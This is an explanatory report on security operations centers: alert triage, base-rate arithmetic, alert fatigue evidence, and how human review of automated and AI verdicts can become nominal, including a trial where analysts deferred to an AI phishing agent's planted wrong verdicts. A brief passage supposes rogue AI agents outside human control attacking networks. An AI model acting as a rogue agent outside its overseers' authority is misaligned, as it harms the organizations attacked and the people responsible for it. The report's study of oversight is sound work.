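# Alert fatigue and nominal human oversight in security operations centers

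## How a security operations center handles an alert

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook for people who run SOCs, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analyzing and responding to incidents. A large company may staff its own SOC around the clock. Other organizations hire an outside firm, and many small businesses have no SOC.

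Most of the work in a security operations center (SOC) arrives as alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. The tools often produce more alerts than the analysts can examine. Long exposure to mostly unimportant alerts can wear down an analyst's attention, which practitioners call alert fatigue. Many SOCs therefore let software judge alerts and act on them while people supervise. That supervision is nominal if it exists in procedure but gives people little power to change what the software does.

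Rogue AI agents are agents outside the authority and control of the people responsible for them. If they attacked networks constantly, human review of the AI systems defending those networks might become largely ceremonial. How much control people keep over a defense that works this way depends on where they make decisions in a security operations center (SOC), which is easiest to see by following a single alert.

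### From a login to an alert

Suppose an employee's account signs in from London at 9:00 and from Madrid at 9:45. Each sign-in leaves a log record that doesn't look odd by itself. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls any observable occurrence of this kind an "event". An "incident" is, roughly, an occurrence that harms or imminently threatens information or systems, or that breaks the law or a security policy. The SOC has to find the few incidents among the events.

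The records go to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs from across the organization and analyzes them together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that different products record the same fact under different names, and that logs from different time zones need a common clock. A one-hour error in that clock could make an ordinary flight between two logins look impossibly fast. If the SIEM receives logs from only ten of an organization's twelve login servers, it has no record of logins on the other two. People decide which logs to collect, usually long before any particular attack.

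The SIEM then applies detection rules. The security company Elastic publishes one for this pattern, known in the industry as impossible travel. The rule, *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, covers successful logins to Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing user accounts. Every 30 minutes, it searches the previous 90 minutes of logins and groups them by user and region. If a user appears in two to five regions, it calculates the speed implied by the distance and the time between logins. It raises an alert if the distance is at least 500 km and the speed is at least 800 km/h. London and Madrid are about 1,260 km apart, so logins 45 minutes apart imply a speed of about 1,680 km/h. The employee's account therefore triggers an alert with a severity of "high."

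The rule runs every half hour, so an intruder could be in the account for up to 30 minutes before the rule raises an alert, even if the logs arrive instantly.

Whoever writes or adjusts the rule has already made several judgments about the case. Elastic's engineers left out background logins that software performs for a user, because these often pass through distant cloud data centers. Microsoft made similar choices in its impossible-travel detection. It stopped counting failed logins, and it suppressed alerts from virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a server somewhere else. Microsoft says these and other changes cut false positives, which are benign events judged malicious, by almost 75%. Elastic warns customers against exempting all cloud providers from its rule, because attackers also rent cloud servers and the exemption could hide their logins.

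### From the queue to containment

The alert now joins a queue, where a tier-1 analyst may pick it up. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes tier 1 as the often junior staff who perform triage, deciding which alerts are real, which are urgent and which they can close. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches any decision. If the Madrid login alert stays at the bottom of the queue, the immediate effect is the same as if an analyst had judged it harmless.

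An analyst who opens the alert first compares the two logins with the employee's habits. The analyst checks whether the Madrid session uses the employee's usual browser and operating system, and whether it comes from a home internet provider or from a rented server of the kind that employees rarely use. Elastic also tells analysts to check what the account did next. A new phone number or authenticator app registered minutes after the login may mean that an intruder is setting up a way to get back in. The analyst can also ask the employee.

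The alert may have an innocent explanation. The employee may be using a company VPN with an exit in Madrid, or a virtual desktop in a distant data center. Mobile carriers also sometimes route traffic through a hub in another country. The analyst weighs all this, then either judges the alert benign and closes it, usually for good, or judges it malicious and escalates it to tier 2.

Tier-2 analysts investigate in more depth. They may look for the same intruder in other accounts. They or a manager then decide whether the evidence meets the organization's criteria for declaring an incident. Tier-3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that no rule has detected. The boundaries between tiers vary by organization. Habibzadeh and colleagues count the SOC's manager as a fourth tier.

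The remaining step is containment, an action that limits the attack. For a stolen account, this could mean disabling it, or ending its open sessions and resetting the password. Containment can fail if it is incomplete. Elastic points out that permissions an intruder has granted to outside applications remain in place after a password reset unless someone revokes them. A person can carry out these steps by hand, or a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can run them from a playbook, which is a predefined sequence of steps. Some of the steps in a playbook may wait for human approval.

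The analyst who reaches the verdict may lack the authority to act on it. Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may keep decisions about critical services for themselves. MITRE recommends that executives sign a charter setting out the SOC's authority. After containment, someone can still decide to restore the account or change the rule that produced the alert.

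### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alerts. If 100 of 1,000,000 events are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the benign events will produce 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
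| All events | about 1,099 | about 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts are real, or about 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of an attack once an alert has appeared:

P(attack | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Benign events outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a detector is "99% accurate," a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Detecting more attacks barely helps, because even if a detector caught all 100 attacks, about 91% of its alerts would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% helps far more, because it leaves about 100 false alerts, and about half of all alerts are then real.

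*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to a small computer installation. It assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms were real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were. Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but a more recent measurement also found that few alerts were real. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues of one large operational environment, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. That is far below the 9% in the worked example. A single environment cannot represent all SOCs, and the figure must depend partly on what the researchers counted as an attack.

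The share of real alerts also rises with the amount of hostile activity. If 10,000 of the million events were malicious, the same detector would produce 9,900 true alerts and about 990 false ones, so about 91% of alerts would be real. The analysts would have roughly ten times as many alerts to examine.

### What the two errors cost

A false positive takes up at least the time an analyst needs to rule it out, and it does more harm if it leads to a response. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behavior for an attack and isolate the user or system, which can interrupt the organization's services.

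When a person or system judges an attack benign (a false negative), the attacker stays inside. In the worked example, the missed attack is one of almost 999,000 events that triggered no alert, and nobody is likely to look for it. Nelson and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident may become more obvious later in an attack, when its impact may be much larger.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study of how to respond to unreliable alarms, points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

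A simple calculation shows how the balance can shift. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *L* the loss from leaving an intruder in the account, and *D* the cost of locking out an innocent employee. If disabling the account would prevent the whole loss, then doing so has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

With *p* at 9%, *L* has to be about ten times *D*. That may be easy to meet for a salesperson's account, since an hour without email is a nuisance and a stolen mailbox can lead to fraud, but *D* could be enormous for an account that keeps a hospital's pharmacy system running. Further investigation helps because it moves *p* up or down before anyone acts, but it also gives an intruder more time.

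### Three ways to oversee the same action

Suppose software has examined the London and Madrid logins and concluded that the account should be disabled. There are three common ways to involve a person.

With a **human in the loop**, the software presents its evidence but cannot act until a person approves. An analyst can approve the action, or reject it after learning that the employee is on a VPN. Until the analyst answers, the account stays open to the employee and to any intruder. Elastic's product documentation, *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, describes a paused workflow that resumes with a record of the response and who gave it.

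With a **human on the loop**, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the system disables an account at 10:00 and shows the action on an analyst's screen. If the analyst recognizes a mistake, she can halt the remaining steps or restore the account within minutes. This works only if someone is watching at 10:00 and has enough information to notice the mistake and the authority to reverse it.

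In **post hoc review**, a person examines the action after it has taken effect. The software disables the account at 10:00, and an analyst reads the case that afternoon or the following week. She can restore the account and correct the rule, but the employee has already lost the time in between. If the software instead wrongly left an account open, the intruder has had access during that time.

The security industry uses these terms inconsistently. Fluency Security's *Human "In" vs "On" the Loop*, a vendor's blog post, uses "on the loop" for an arrangement in which a person checks the action afterward, which merges live supervision with later review. D3 Security's *What Is Human in the Loop?*, from another vendor, criticizes the current use of "human in the loop" for both genuine approval gates and rubber stamps after the fact. A buyer therefore learns little from the label alone, and more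 from asking what the software can do before a person responds and what that person can still change.

One SOC can use all three arrangements at once. It might let software quarantine suspicious emails and have staff review a sample each week, because a harmless email is easy to release. It might also let software disable ordinary employees' accounts while an analyst watches, and require a manager's approval before anyone shuts down the server that processes customer payments.

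## Alert fatigue and what the evidence for it shows

Human oversight helps only if the person pays attention, whether they approve an action beforehand, watch it happen or review it afterward. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows long exposure to mostly unimportant alerts. The idea comes from hospitals, where staff who hear monitors beep all day can stop reacting to them, even when a patient is in danger. *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, a guide from Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, traces the security industry's use of the term to the 2010s and 2020s, as organizations bought more and more detection tools.

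People apply the term "alert fatigue" to analysts who have stopped paying attention, but also to analysts who have too little time, have good reason to ignore a particular alert, or are exhausted by their jobs. These problems need different solutions. More staff would help with a shortage of time, for example, but would do little about a badly written detection rule.

Even a formal definition can mix them up. Ndichu and colleagues write that alert fatigue emerges when at least one of three measures exceeds what a SOC can tolerate:

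- the uninvestigated rate
- the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious
- the loss of accuracy over a shift, Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the analysts' accuracy after *t* hours

If an analyst judges 95% of alerts correctly at the start of a shift and 85% eight hours later, accuracy has fallen by 10 percentage points. This loss of accuracy is the only one of the measures that captures a decline in attention. A SOC with two analysts and 5,000 daily alerts will have a high uninvestigated rate however attentive the analysts are. People usually fear that analysts will dismiss real attacks, and an analyst who keeps mistaking harmless alerts for attacks is making the opposite error. Even when accuracy falls, the alerts may not be the cause, because people tire at the end of any long shift. To attribute the drop to the alerts, a researcher would have to compare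 the shift with an equally long one that had fewer of them.

### The 200th identical alert

Suppose an analyst has received the same alert 199 times this month about an outdated version of Java on an employee's laptop. When the 200th arrives, she closes it as benign without opening it. The SOC's records show only that she closed it after two seconds.

The analyst may not have had time to open the alert. If 300 others are waiting and her shift ends in 20 minutes, she has to skip something. In that case the cause is a backlog, and she would have opened the alert on a quiet afternoon.

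Or she may have ignored the alert because she knows that the company's accounting software needs the old version of Java and that management has accepted the risk. That would be sensible, although it would be better to change the rule so that it stops producing alerts for those laptops.

A long run of harmless alerts is a weaker reason than it seems. Suppose analysts investigated all 199 and found nothing wrong, but nobody knows why the alerts keep coming. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the probability that the next one is malicious at

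(0 + 1) / (199 + 2) = 1/201 ≈ 0.5%

This treats the alerts as independent cases with the same unknown probability of being malicious. If checking an alert takes five minutes, it is worth doing when a missed attack would do more harm than losing 201 × 5 minutes, or about 17 hours, of work. Many intrusions do far more harm than that. The analyst therefore needs to know why the alerts are harmless, and she can't learn that from their number alone.

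The record is also only as reliable as the investigations behind it. If the analyst closed the last 150 alerts without reading them, only 49 of the 199 alerts listed as benign in the SOC's database support her judgment, and the same formula gives 1/51, or about 2%.

Burnout, by contrast, is exhaustion with the job as a whole, and an analyst can investigate every alert carefully and still be burned out. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of SOC staff, cites earlier research that traces burnout to management problems such as how SOCs assess performance. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which gives even a fresh and attentive analyst a reason to close an easy alert unread.

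The analyst has alert fatigue if she had time to open the alert, had no good reason to assume it was harmless, and would have opened it before the earlier ones wore her down. Her manager could check by planting a test alert with the same headline and clear signs of an attack in the details. If she catches it when she is fresh but misses it after hundreds of false alerts, given equal time, her long exposure to false alerts is a likely explanation.

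Most of the published evidence on alert fatigue is indirect. Surveys and interviews are good evidence of what analysts think about their alerts. Logs are better evidence of how many alerts arrive and what causes them, but they don't record whether anyone was paying attention. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in a simplified task. Accounts of breaches can trace what happened to one important alert, but they often don't explain why people reacted as they did.

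### What analysts say about their alerts

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. Respondents were evenly split on whether their tools frequently miss attacks.

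Respondents' workloads differed widely. One reported that one in every 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat. Another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200, a rate 25 times as high.

The 99% in the paper's title comes from a single lead analyst, who told the interviewers that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. This was the analyst's impression, and it didn't necessarily mean that the tools were wrong 99% of the time. When the researchers asked what counts as a false positive, analysts distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. In a false alarm, a tool raises an alarm although no real security event has occurred. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly finds what it was set up to detect, but there is a legitimate explanation.

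Outdated Java is one of the study's examples of a benign trigger. A SOC manager explained that the rule correctly identifies vulnerable versions, but many companies have a lot of them, so it produces many alerts. The same manager had a customer who sells "drop tables," apparently a kind of fold-down side table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website, because "drop table" is also the command for deleting a database table. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, since a real attacker might use the same words. An analyst can reasonably expect the next such alarm to be another sale, but still has to check it.

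Explaining a benign trigger often requires knowledge that the SOC doesn't have. One analyst described a sudden flood of network diagnostic messages that not even the networking team at the next desks could explain. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. A more accurate detector would still have raised this alarm, which an email to the SOC would have prevented.

Alahmadi and colleagues argue that the tedium of checking alarms can eventually desensitize analysts, but their interviews give clearer evidence of mistrust than of desensitization. One incident responder had little respect for alarms from tools that don't explain what triggered them, but "high respect" for alarms that combine evidence from several sources. If this person had simply become desensitized, I would expect them to have little respect for either kind.

 

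Staff at outsourced SOCs said their analysts tend to pass doubtful alarms on to customers rather than ignore them, because a missed attack could make the SOC look incompetent or lead to a fine.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, reached a different conclusion about false positives. Of the 18 SOC analysts and managers they interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. The published percentages imply that one of eight analysts and two of ten managers disagreed, so the paper's introduction slightly overstates the result when it says that no interviewee saw a major problem. Managers being out of touch with the queue does not seem to explain the result, because analysts were even less likely than managers to call false positives a major issue.

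The interviewees attributed this to tuning. All of them corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and one manager was proud of the SOC's routine for doing so. Another warned that a SOC could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real attacks. A SOC with few alerts may therefore have good rules, or it may have stopped looking for certain threats.

The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, so an analyst who regards the Java alert as correct but useless might not count it as a false positive. This is plausible, but neither study gave both groups the same definition, and both samples are small.

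Five interviewees in Kokulu and colleagues' study complained about volume. The paper's introduction describes this as a concern about alert data, but in the detailed findings the complaint is about threat intelligence feeds, which are subscriptions to information about known attackers and their methods. One manager's collection had grown from 17 to 20 terabytes in two months. This is a real case of information overload but poor evidence about alerts.

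The most common complaint in that study was low visibility. About 71% of analysts and 60% of managers said they lacked a complete picture of the network they were defending. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing better detection rules, contrasts this worry about coverage with research that blames unnecessary work on rules that aren't specific enough. A SOC can have both problems, with too many alerts about harmless events and none about some attacks.

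Vendors publish larger numbers. A guide from Vectra AI reports that organizations received an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2026 and that 63% went unaddressed. These figures are self-reported, the guide doesn't give the number of respondents, and Vectra AI sells a product that it says reduces alert noise. The guide also cites a much lower estimate from Microsoft and the research firm Omdia, that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated.

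Even if the 63% figure is right, it doesn't measure fatigue, because it could include alerts that nobody had time to open and alerts that analysts sensibly ignored. By Vectra AI's own figures, the daily volume has fallen by a third from 4,484 in 2023. The guide also lists 2,992 as a benchmark for alerts per analyst, although elsewhere it describes the number as an average per organization. In a SOC with ten analysts, that mistake would overstate each person's workload tenfold.

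### Four years of alerts from one SOC

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted alerts directly, working with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research center at the University of Illinois. The center's network monitoring tool produced 115,617,526 alerts over 1,329 days of data between April 2018 and July 2022, or about 87,000 a day. This is a minimum for the SOC's total, because the researchers had no access to alerts from its other tools.

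The SOC received an average of 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,000 a day from December 2020, by which time it had refined its rules. It had also begun to block some hostile addresses automatically, which handled 44.9% of the alerts in the later period. That left about 13,764 a day, or roughly 1,500 for each of the SOC's nine members, so they can't have examined each one closely.

The researchers then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

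| Cause | Share of alerts | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.9% | about 7.06 million |
| Failed attack attempts | 27.4% | about 3.95 million |
| Unknown | 23.7% | about 3.42 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

The 0.01% figure, which Ndichu and colleagues cite as one in 10,000, includes only attacks that succeeded, because Yang and colleagues count only those as "true". If failed attempts are included, more than 27% of the alerts came from hostile activity. An analyst may have nothing to do about a failed attempt, but the alert was still correct.

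The figure also rests on only three attacks. Of the 1,114 alerts, 1,101 came from one incident in November 2021, when an intruder broke into a server through a misconfigured database and used it to attack other computers. The server made 1,069 login attempts against outside machines, and each one set off an alert. The other two attacks account for the remaining 13 alerts. Without the database incident, the share would have been about one in 1.1 million. The reported figure is therefore a poor guide to how many separate attacks an analyst can expect to find.

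The benign triggers support what Alahmadi and colleagues heard in their interviews, though the category is broader here. It includes about 2.7 million alerts set off by outside companies that the center had hired to test its defenses, and about 2.55 million notices that logging had failed. These notices are unrelated to attacks, so they aren't quite what the interviewed analysts meant by a benign trigger.

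The researchers had to do a lot of manual work to find the benign triggers because the SOC hadn't documented all of them. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

Eleven successful attacks occurred during the period covered by the alert data, and the network alerts did not reveal four of them. Account holders noticed two, and the SOC learned of the other two from other people or tools. The intruders had mostly used stolen accounts and caused little suspicious network activity. Even perfectly attentive analysts would have missed these four attacks if they had relied on the network alerts.

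The analysts sometimes caught incidents despite the volume of alerts. In one case, someone used an internal account to mine Bitcoin on the center's computers. The SOC caught it, although only one of that day's 24,921 alerts was relevant. The staff had written a rule for this kind of activity after missing an earlier mining case.

These 11 cases don't show how often analysts overlook attacks, because an attack that nobody discovered would not be on the list. Some undiscovered attacks may be among the 3.4 million unexplained alerts. The SOC is also unusual because its open research network accepts legitimate connections from all over the world. The logs are strong evidence that this SOC had the conditions that could cause alert fatigue, but they don't measure attention, so they don't show whether its analysts had it.

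### Experiments on rare attacks and false alarms

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, dropping by about the same amount each time the attack rate fell by the same factor.

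The authors call the consequence a "prevalence paradox." A good filter removes most attacks before a person sees them, which makes the person worse at catching the rest. As an invented example, suppose an employee receives 200 malicious emails and catches 90%, missing 20. A filter then stops 190 of them, and the employee catches only 70% of the remaining ten, missing three. The filter has still made the company safer, but anyone who assumed the employee would still catch 90% would have expected only one miss.

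This is good evidence for an effect of rarity but weaker evidence for fatigue, because all the groups handled the same number of emails. People who rarely see an attack may stop expecting one, even if they aren't exhausted. A long run of harmless emails might also dull their attention, but comparing the groups can't separate the two explanations.

Applying the result to a SOC also takes some caution. The participants judged emails, while an analyst looks at events that a tool has already flagged as suspicious. The lowest attack rate in the experiment was 100 times the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured, and nobody knows whether the same pattern holds at a rate that low.

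Experiments with security alerts themselves are scarce. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) noted that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance, even though often more than 95% of an intrusion detection system's alarms are false. They built a platform for such experiments and a set of test alarms drawn from real ones at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and ran a controlled experiment on the platform as a first check of the test alarms' quality.

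An experimenter can use a platform like this to change the share of false alarms and see how people respond, but the result would be hard to interpret. Raising the share from 50% to 95% in a set of 100 alarms gives people more reason to distrust the tool. It also cuts the number of real attacks from 50 to five, so either mistrust or the rarity of attacks could explain a change in how people respond. A test for fatigue would keep the share of false alarms constant and vary how many alarms people have already seen. If people who have judged 500 alarms do worse than people who have judged 50, the exposure itself is the likely cause.

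In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) used a task closer to everyday work. They gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases drawn from its own alarms and asked for a verdict and a written explanation for each. In one case, a scheduled vulnerability scan had set off 15 alerts, which analysts could easily explain if they looked up the scanner's address in the SOC's list of equipment. The analysts' verdicts were right 83% of the time, but 61% of their explanations were wrong or imprecise. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

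This is not a test of fatigue, because six cases are too few to tire anyone. It is still relevant to the analyst with the Java alerts, who may be right 199 times because the alert looks familiar, without knowing what makes it harmless. If the 200th alert has a different cause, familiarity will not help her notice, even if she is rested when she opens it.

### The alert in the Target breach

The most famous example of alert fatigue is the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which attackers stole data from 40 million payment cards. Vectra AI calls it a textbook case and writes that analysts missed the crucial alert among thousands of daily notifications, but researchers who retell the case describe it differently.

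According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection tool from FireEye months earlier. The tool detected the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. Staff at Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. On this account, at least one team saw the alert and thought it was important enough to pass on, so it was not lost in the queue.

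It is less clear what happened in Minneapolis. Someone may have examined the alert and judged it harmless, or accepted that it was real and failed to respond. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff might have been skeptical of the new tool. Kokulu and colleagues write that the main SOC failed to act "for unknown reasons." The best description is that people saw the alert and did not act on it. Fatigue could have contributed, but so could mistrust of the tool or confusion about who was responsible, and these accounts don't contain the evidence to choose between them.

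Vectra AI also blames alert fatigue for the 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit bureau, which exposed 147 million records. It says "patch alerts" about a software flaw got lost in a backlog. But a notice that software needs an update differs from an alert about a possible attack, and a backlog reflects a shortage of time. The example is consistent with staff having too much to do, but it is weak evidence that analysts had stopped paying attention.

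Target's FireEye tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, without anyone noticing the alert, but the company's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because most SOCs see too many false alarms to trust a tool with actions that could disrupt the business.

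## Deference to automated verdicts

As tools improve, analysts may accept their verdicts too readily, the opposite of the distrust shown by Target's security staff. The SOC then repeats the tools' mistakes. Such excessive trust can be hard to detect because accepting a reliable tool's verdict is often sensible.

### Why an analyst agrees with the software

Suppose software examines the London and Madrid logins and labels the alert benign, with the explanation that the Madrid address belongs to the company's VPN. An analyst reads this and closes the alert. But the address actually belongs to a rented server, and an intruder is in the account.

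The analyst may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgment without seeking or weighing other evidence. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews 48 articles on the subject and describes analysts who rely too much on automation and don't look for information that could confirm or contradict it. Their paper *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024) describes people who rely too much on a system even when contradictory information is present. An analyst who never looks up the Madrid address has failed to seek evidence, perhaps because she was in a hurry. If she looks it up, sees that it belongs to a server rental company and closes the alert anyway, she has failed to weigh the evidence, and more time might not have helped.

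Rubber-stamping is approving a verdict or action without an examination that could have led to rejection. An analyst who approves 40 verdicts in a minute is rubber-stamping, whether or not she trusts the software. An analyst who carefully reads the software's summary of each case is also rubber-stamping if nothing in the summary could reveal a mistake.

An analyst is justified in relying on the software when she has good evidence that it is right often enough. Suppose the SOC has independently checked 10,000 of the software's benign verdicts on impossible-travel alerts and found five errors. If each check takes ten minutes, she would need about 333 hours, on average, to find one more, and she could reasonably spend that time on something else. In *Humans and Automation*, Tilbury and Flowerday recommend that analysts calibrate their reliance in this way, using tools that perform well and being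 wary of inconsistent ones.

An analyst can have excellent reasons to rely on a tool and still rubber-stamp its verdicts. This becomes a problem if her SOC counts her approval as a second check. If the software is wrong five times in 10,000 and she approves everything, the verdicts she approves are also wrong five times in 10,000.

An analyst also needs evidence about the particular verdict she is reviewing. If she knows only that 95% of a tool's verdicts are correct, she can't tell which of today's verdicts are wrong. Tilbury and Flowerday's review therefore recommends that tools disclose their reliability over time and, separately, their confidence in each recommendation.

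### A trial with planted errors

A researcher who wants to measure deference has to know which verdicts are wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, arranged this by planting errors. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product, an AI agent that investigates emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. (Phishing emails try to trick people into actions such as revealing a password.)

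Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and assigned them randomly to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 analysts) saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious first. They also saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation.
- The "Blind" group (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

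Each analyst judged whether 25 emails were malicious, using evidence such as screenshots, the email's text and a list of its links. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of the 93 malicious, and the agent had been right about all 93.

Because the agent had made no errors, Bono created some by reversing its verdict on certain emails and attaching a plausible explanation. For example, an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 received the explanation the agent had written for a harmless email about Microsoft 365. Each queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts (four attacks and 19 harmless emails), one attack wrongly labeled "not malicious", and one harmless email wrongly labeled "malicious". Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its other verdicts were correct, which was true of their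 queue.

The control group never saw the verdicts, so its results show how people judge such emails unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's judgment | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious," correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| "Not malicious," correct | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| "Malicious," wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| "Not malicious," wrong | Not malicious | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

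The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time (about 26 of 56 analysts), compared with 17% in the control group (about nine of 52). But the verdicts helped analysts with harmless emails, which the Aware group judged correctly 86% of the time and the control group 65%. A "not malicious" verdict apparently made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, whether or not it was.

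The agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on analysts' judgments. The Aware group accepted 54% of them, while the control group judged the same kind of email malicious 48% of the time. The Aware group also spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails. Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Each analyst saw only one email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, drawn from a pool of only five. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 13 percentage points lower in the Aware group to about 24 points higher. The trial therefore can't rule out that wrong "malicious" verdicts mislead many analysts.

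The order of the emails may also explain the extra time. The Aware group saw most of the attacks at the start, when they were still learning the task, while attacks were scattered through the control group's queue. Comparing the Aware group with the Blind group, which saw the emails in the same order, could show how much the order mattered. But Bono's published results on time and planted errors compare the Aware group only with the control group.

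The order of the emails could also explain some of the missed attacks. The Aware group's first five emails included four attacks, and the next 20 included one. Sawyer and Hancock's experiment suggests that people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. The verdicts are still more likely to be the main cause, since people have little time to get used to harmless emails in a queue of 25.

The trial does not show that analysts rubber-stamped the "not malicious" verdicts. The Aware group spent about 24% less time than the control group on harmless emails, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the Aware group caught the planted attack, so many of them must have examined the email. It seems more likely that most analysts looked at the evidence and that the verdict changed how they interpreted it.

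### When deferring is good reasoning

Bono paid analysts according to their speed and accuracy. They earned four points for each attack and one for each harmless email they identified correctly. A perfect score was 40.

An analyst who copied all of the agent's verdicts without opening any emails would have missed every planted attack but still been right about 23 of the 25 emails and scored 35 points. Based on the percentages in the table, the Aware group averaged about 33 points and the control group about 29, so copying the agent would have beaten both averages in far less time.

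An analyst who did open the emails could also have had good reason to defer. The control group judged 83% of the attacks used for the wrong "not malicious" verdicts to be malicious, but also 35% of ordinary harmless emails. An unaided analyst's suspicion is therefore fairly weak evidence. Suppose an analyst with this level of skill opens an email that the agent has cleared and finds it suspicious. She has been told that 5% of cleared emails are attacks, so Bayes' theorem gives

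P(attack | cleared, suspicious) = (0.05 × 0.83) / (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.35) ≈ 0.11

She scores four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email, so she should answer "malicious" only if the probability of an attack is above 20%. At 11%, she will score more on average by ignoring her suspicion and agreeing with the agent.

This calculation assumes that all suspicions are equally strong and that the agent and the analyst make unrelated mistakes. But a link to a fake login page should change her mind, while an odd turn of phrase probably shouldn't. Under Bono's scoring, evidence justifies overruling the agent only if it is about five times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless email.

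As with the decision to disable an account, the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed attack were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 5%, and the analyst should act on her suspicion. A SOC that tells its analysts how accurate a tool is, but not how harmful its errors are, hasn't given them enough information to decide when to defer to it.

### Whether people should review the emails that the agent clears

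Bono's main practical conclusion is that analysts don't need to review emails that the agent judges not malicious, which the product already closes automatically. He argues that analysts who see the agent's verdict will probably agree with it, so a review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

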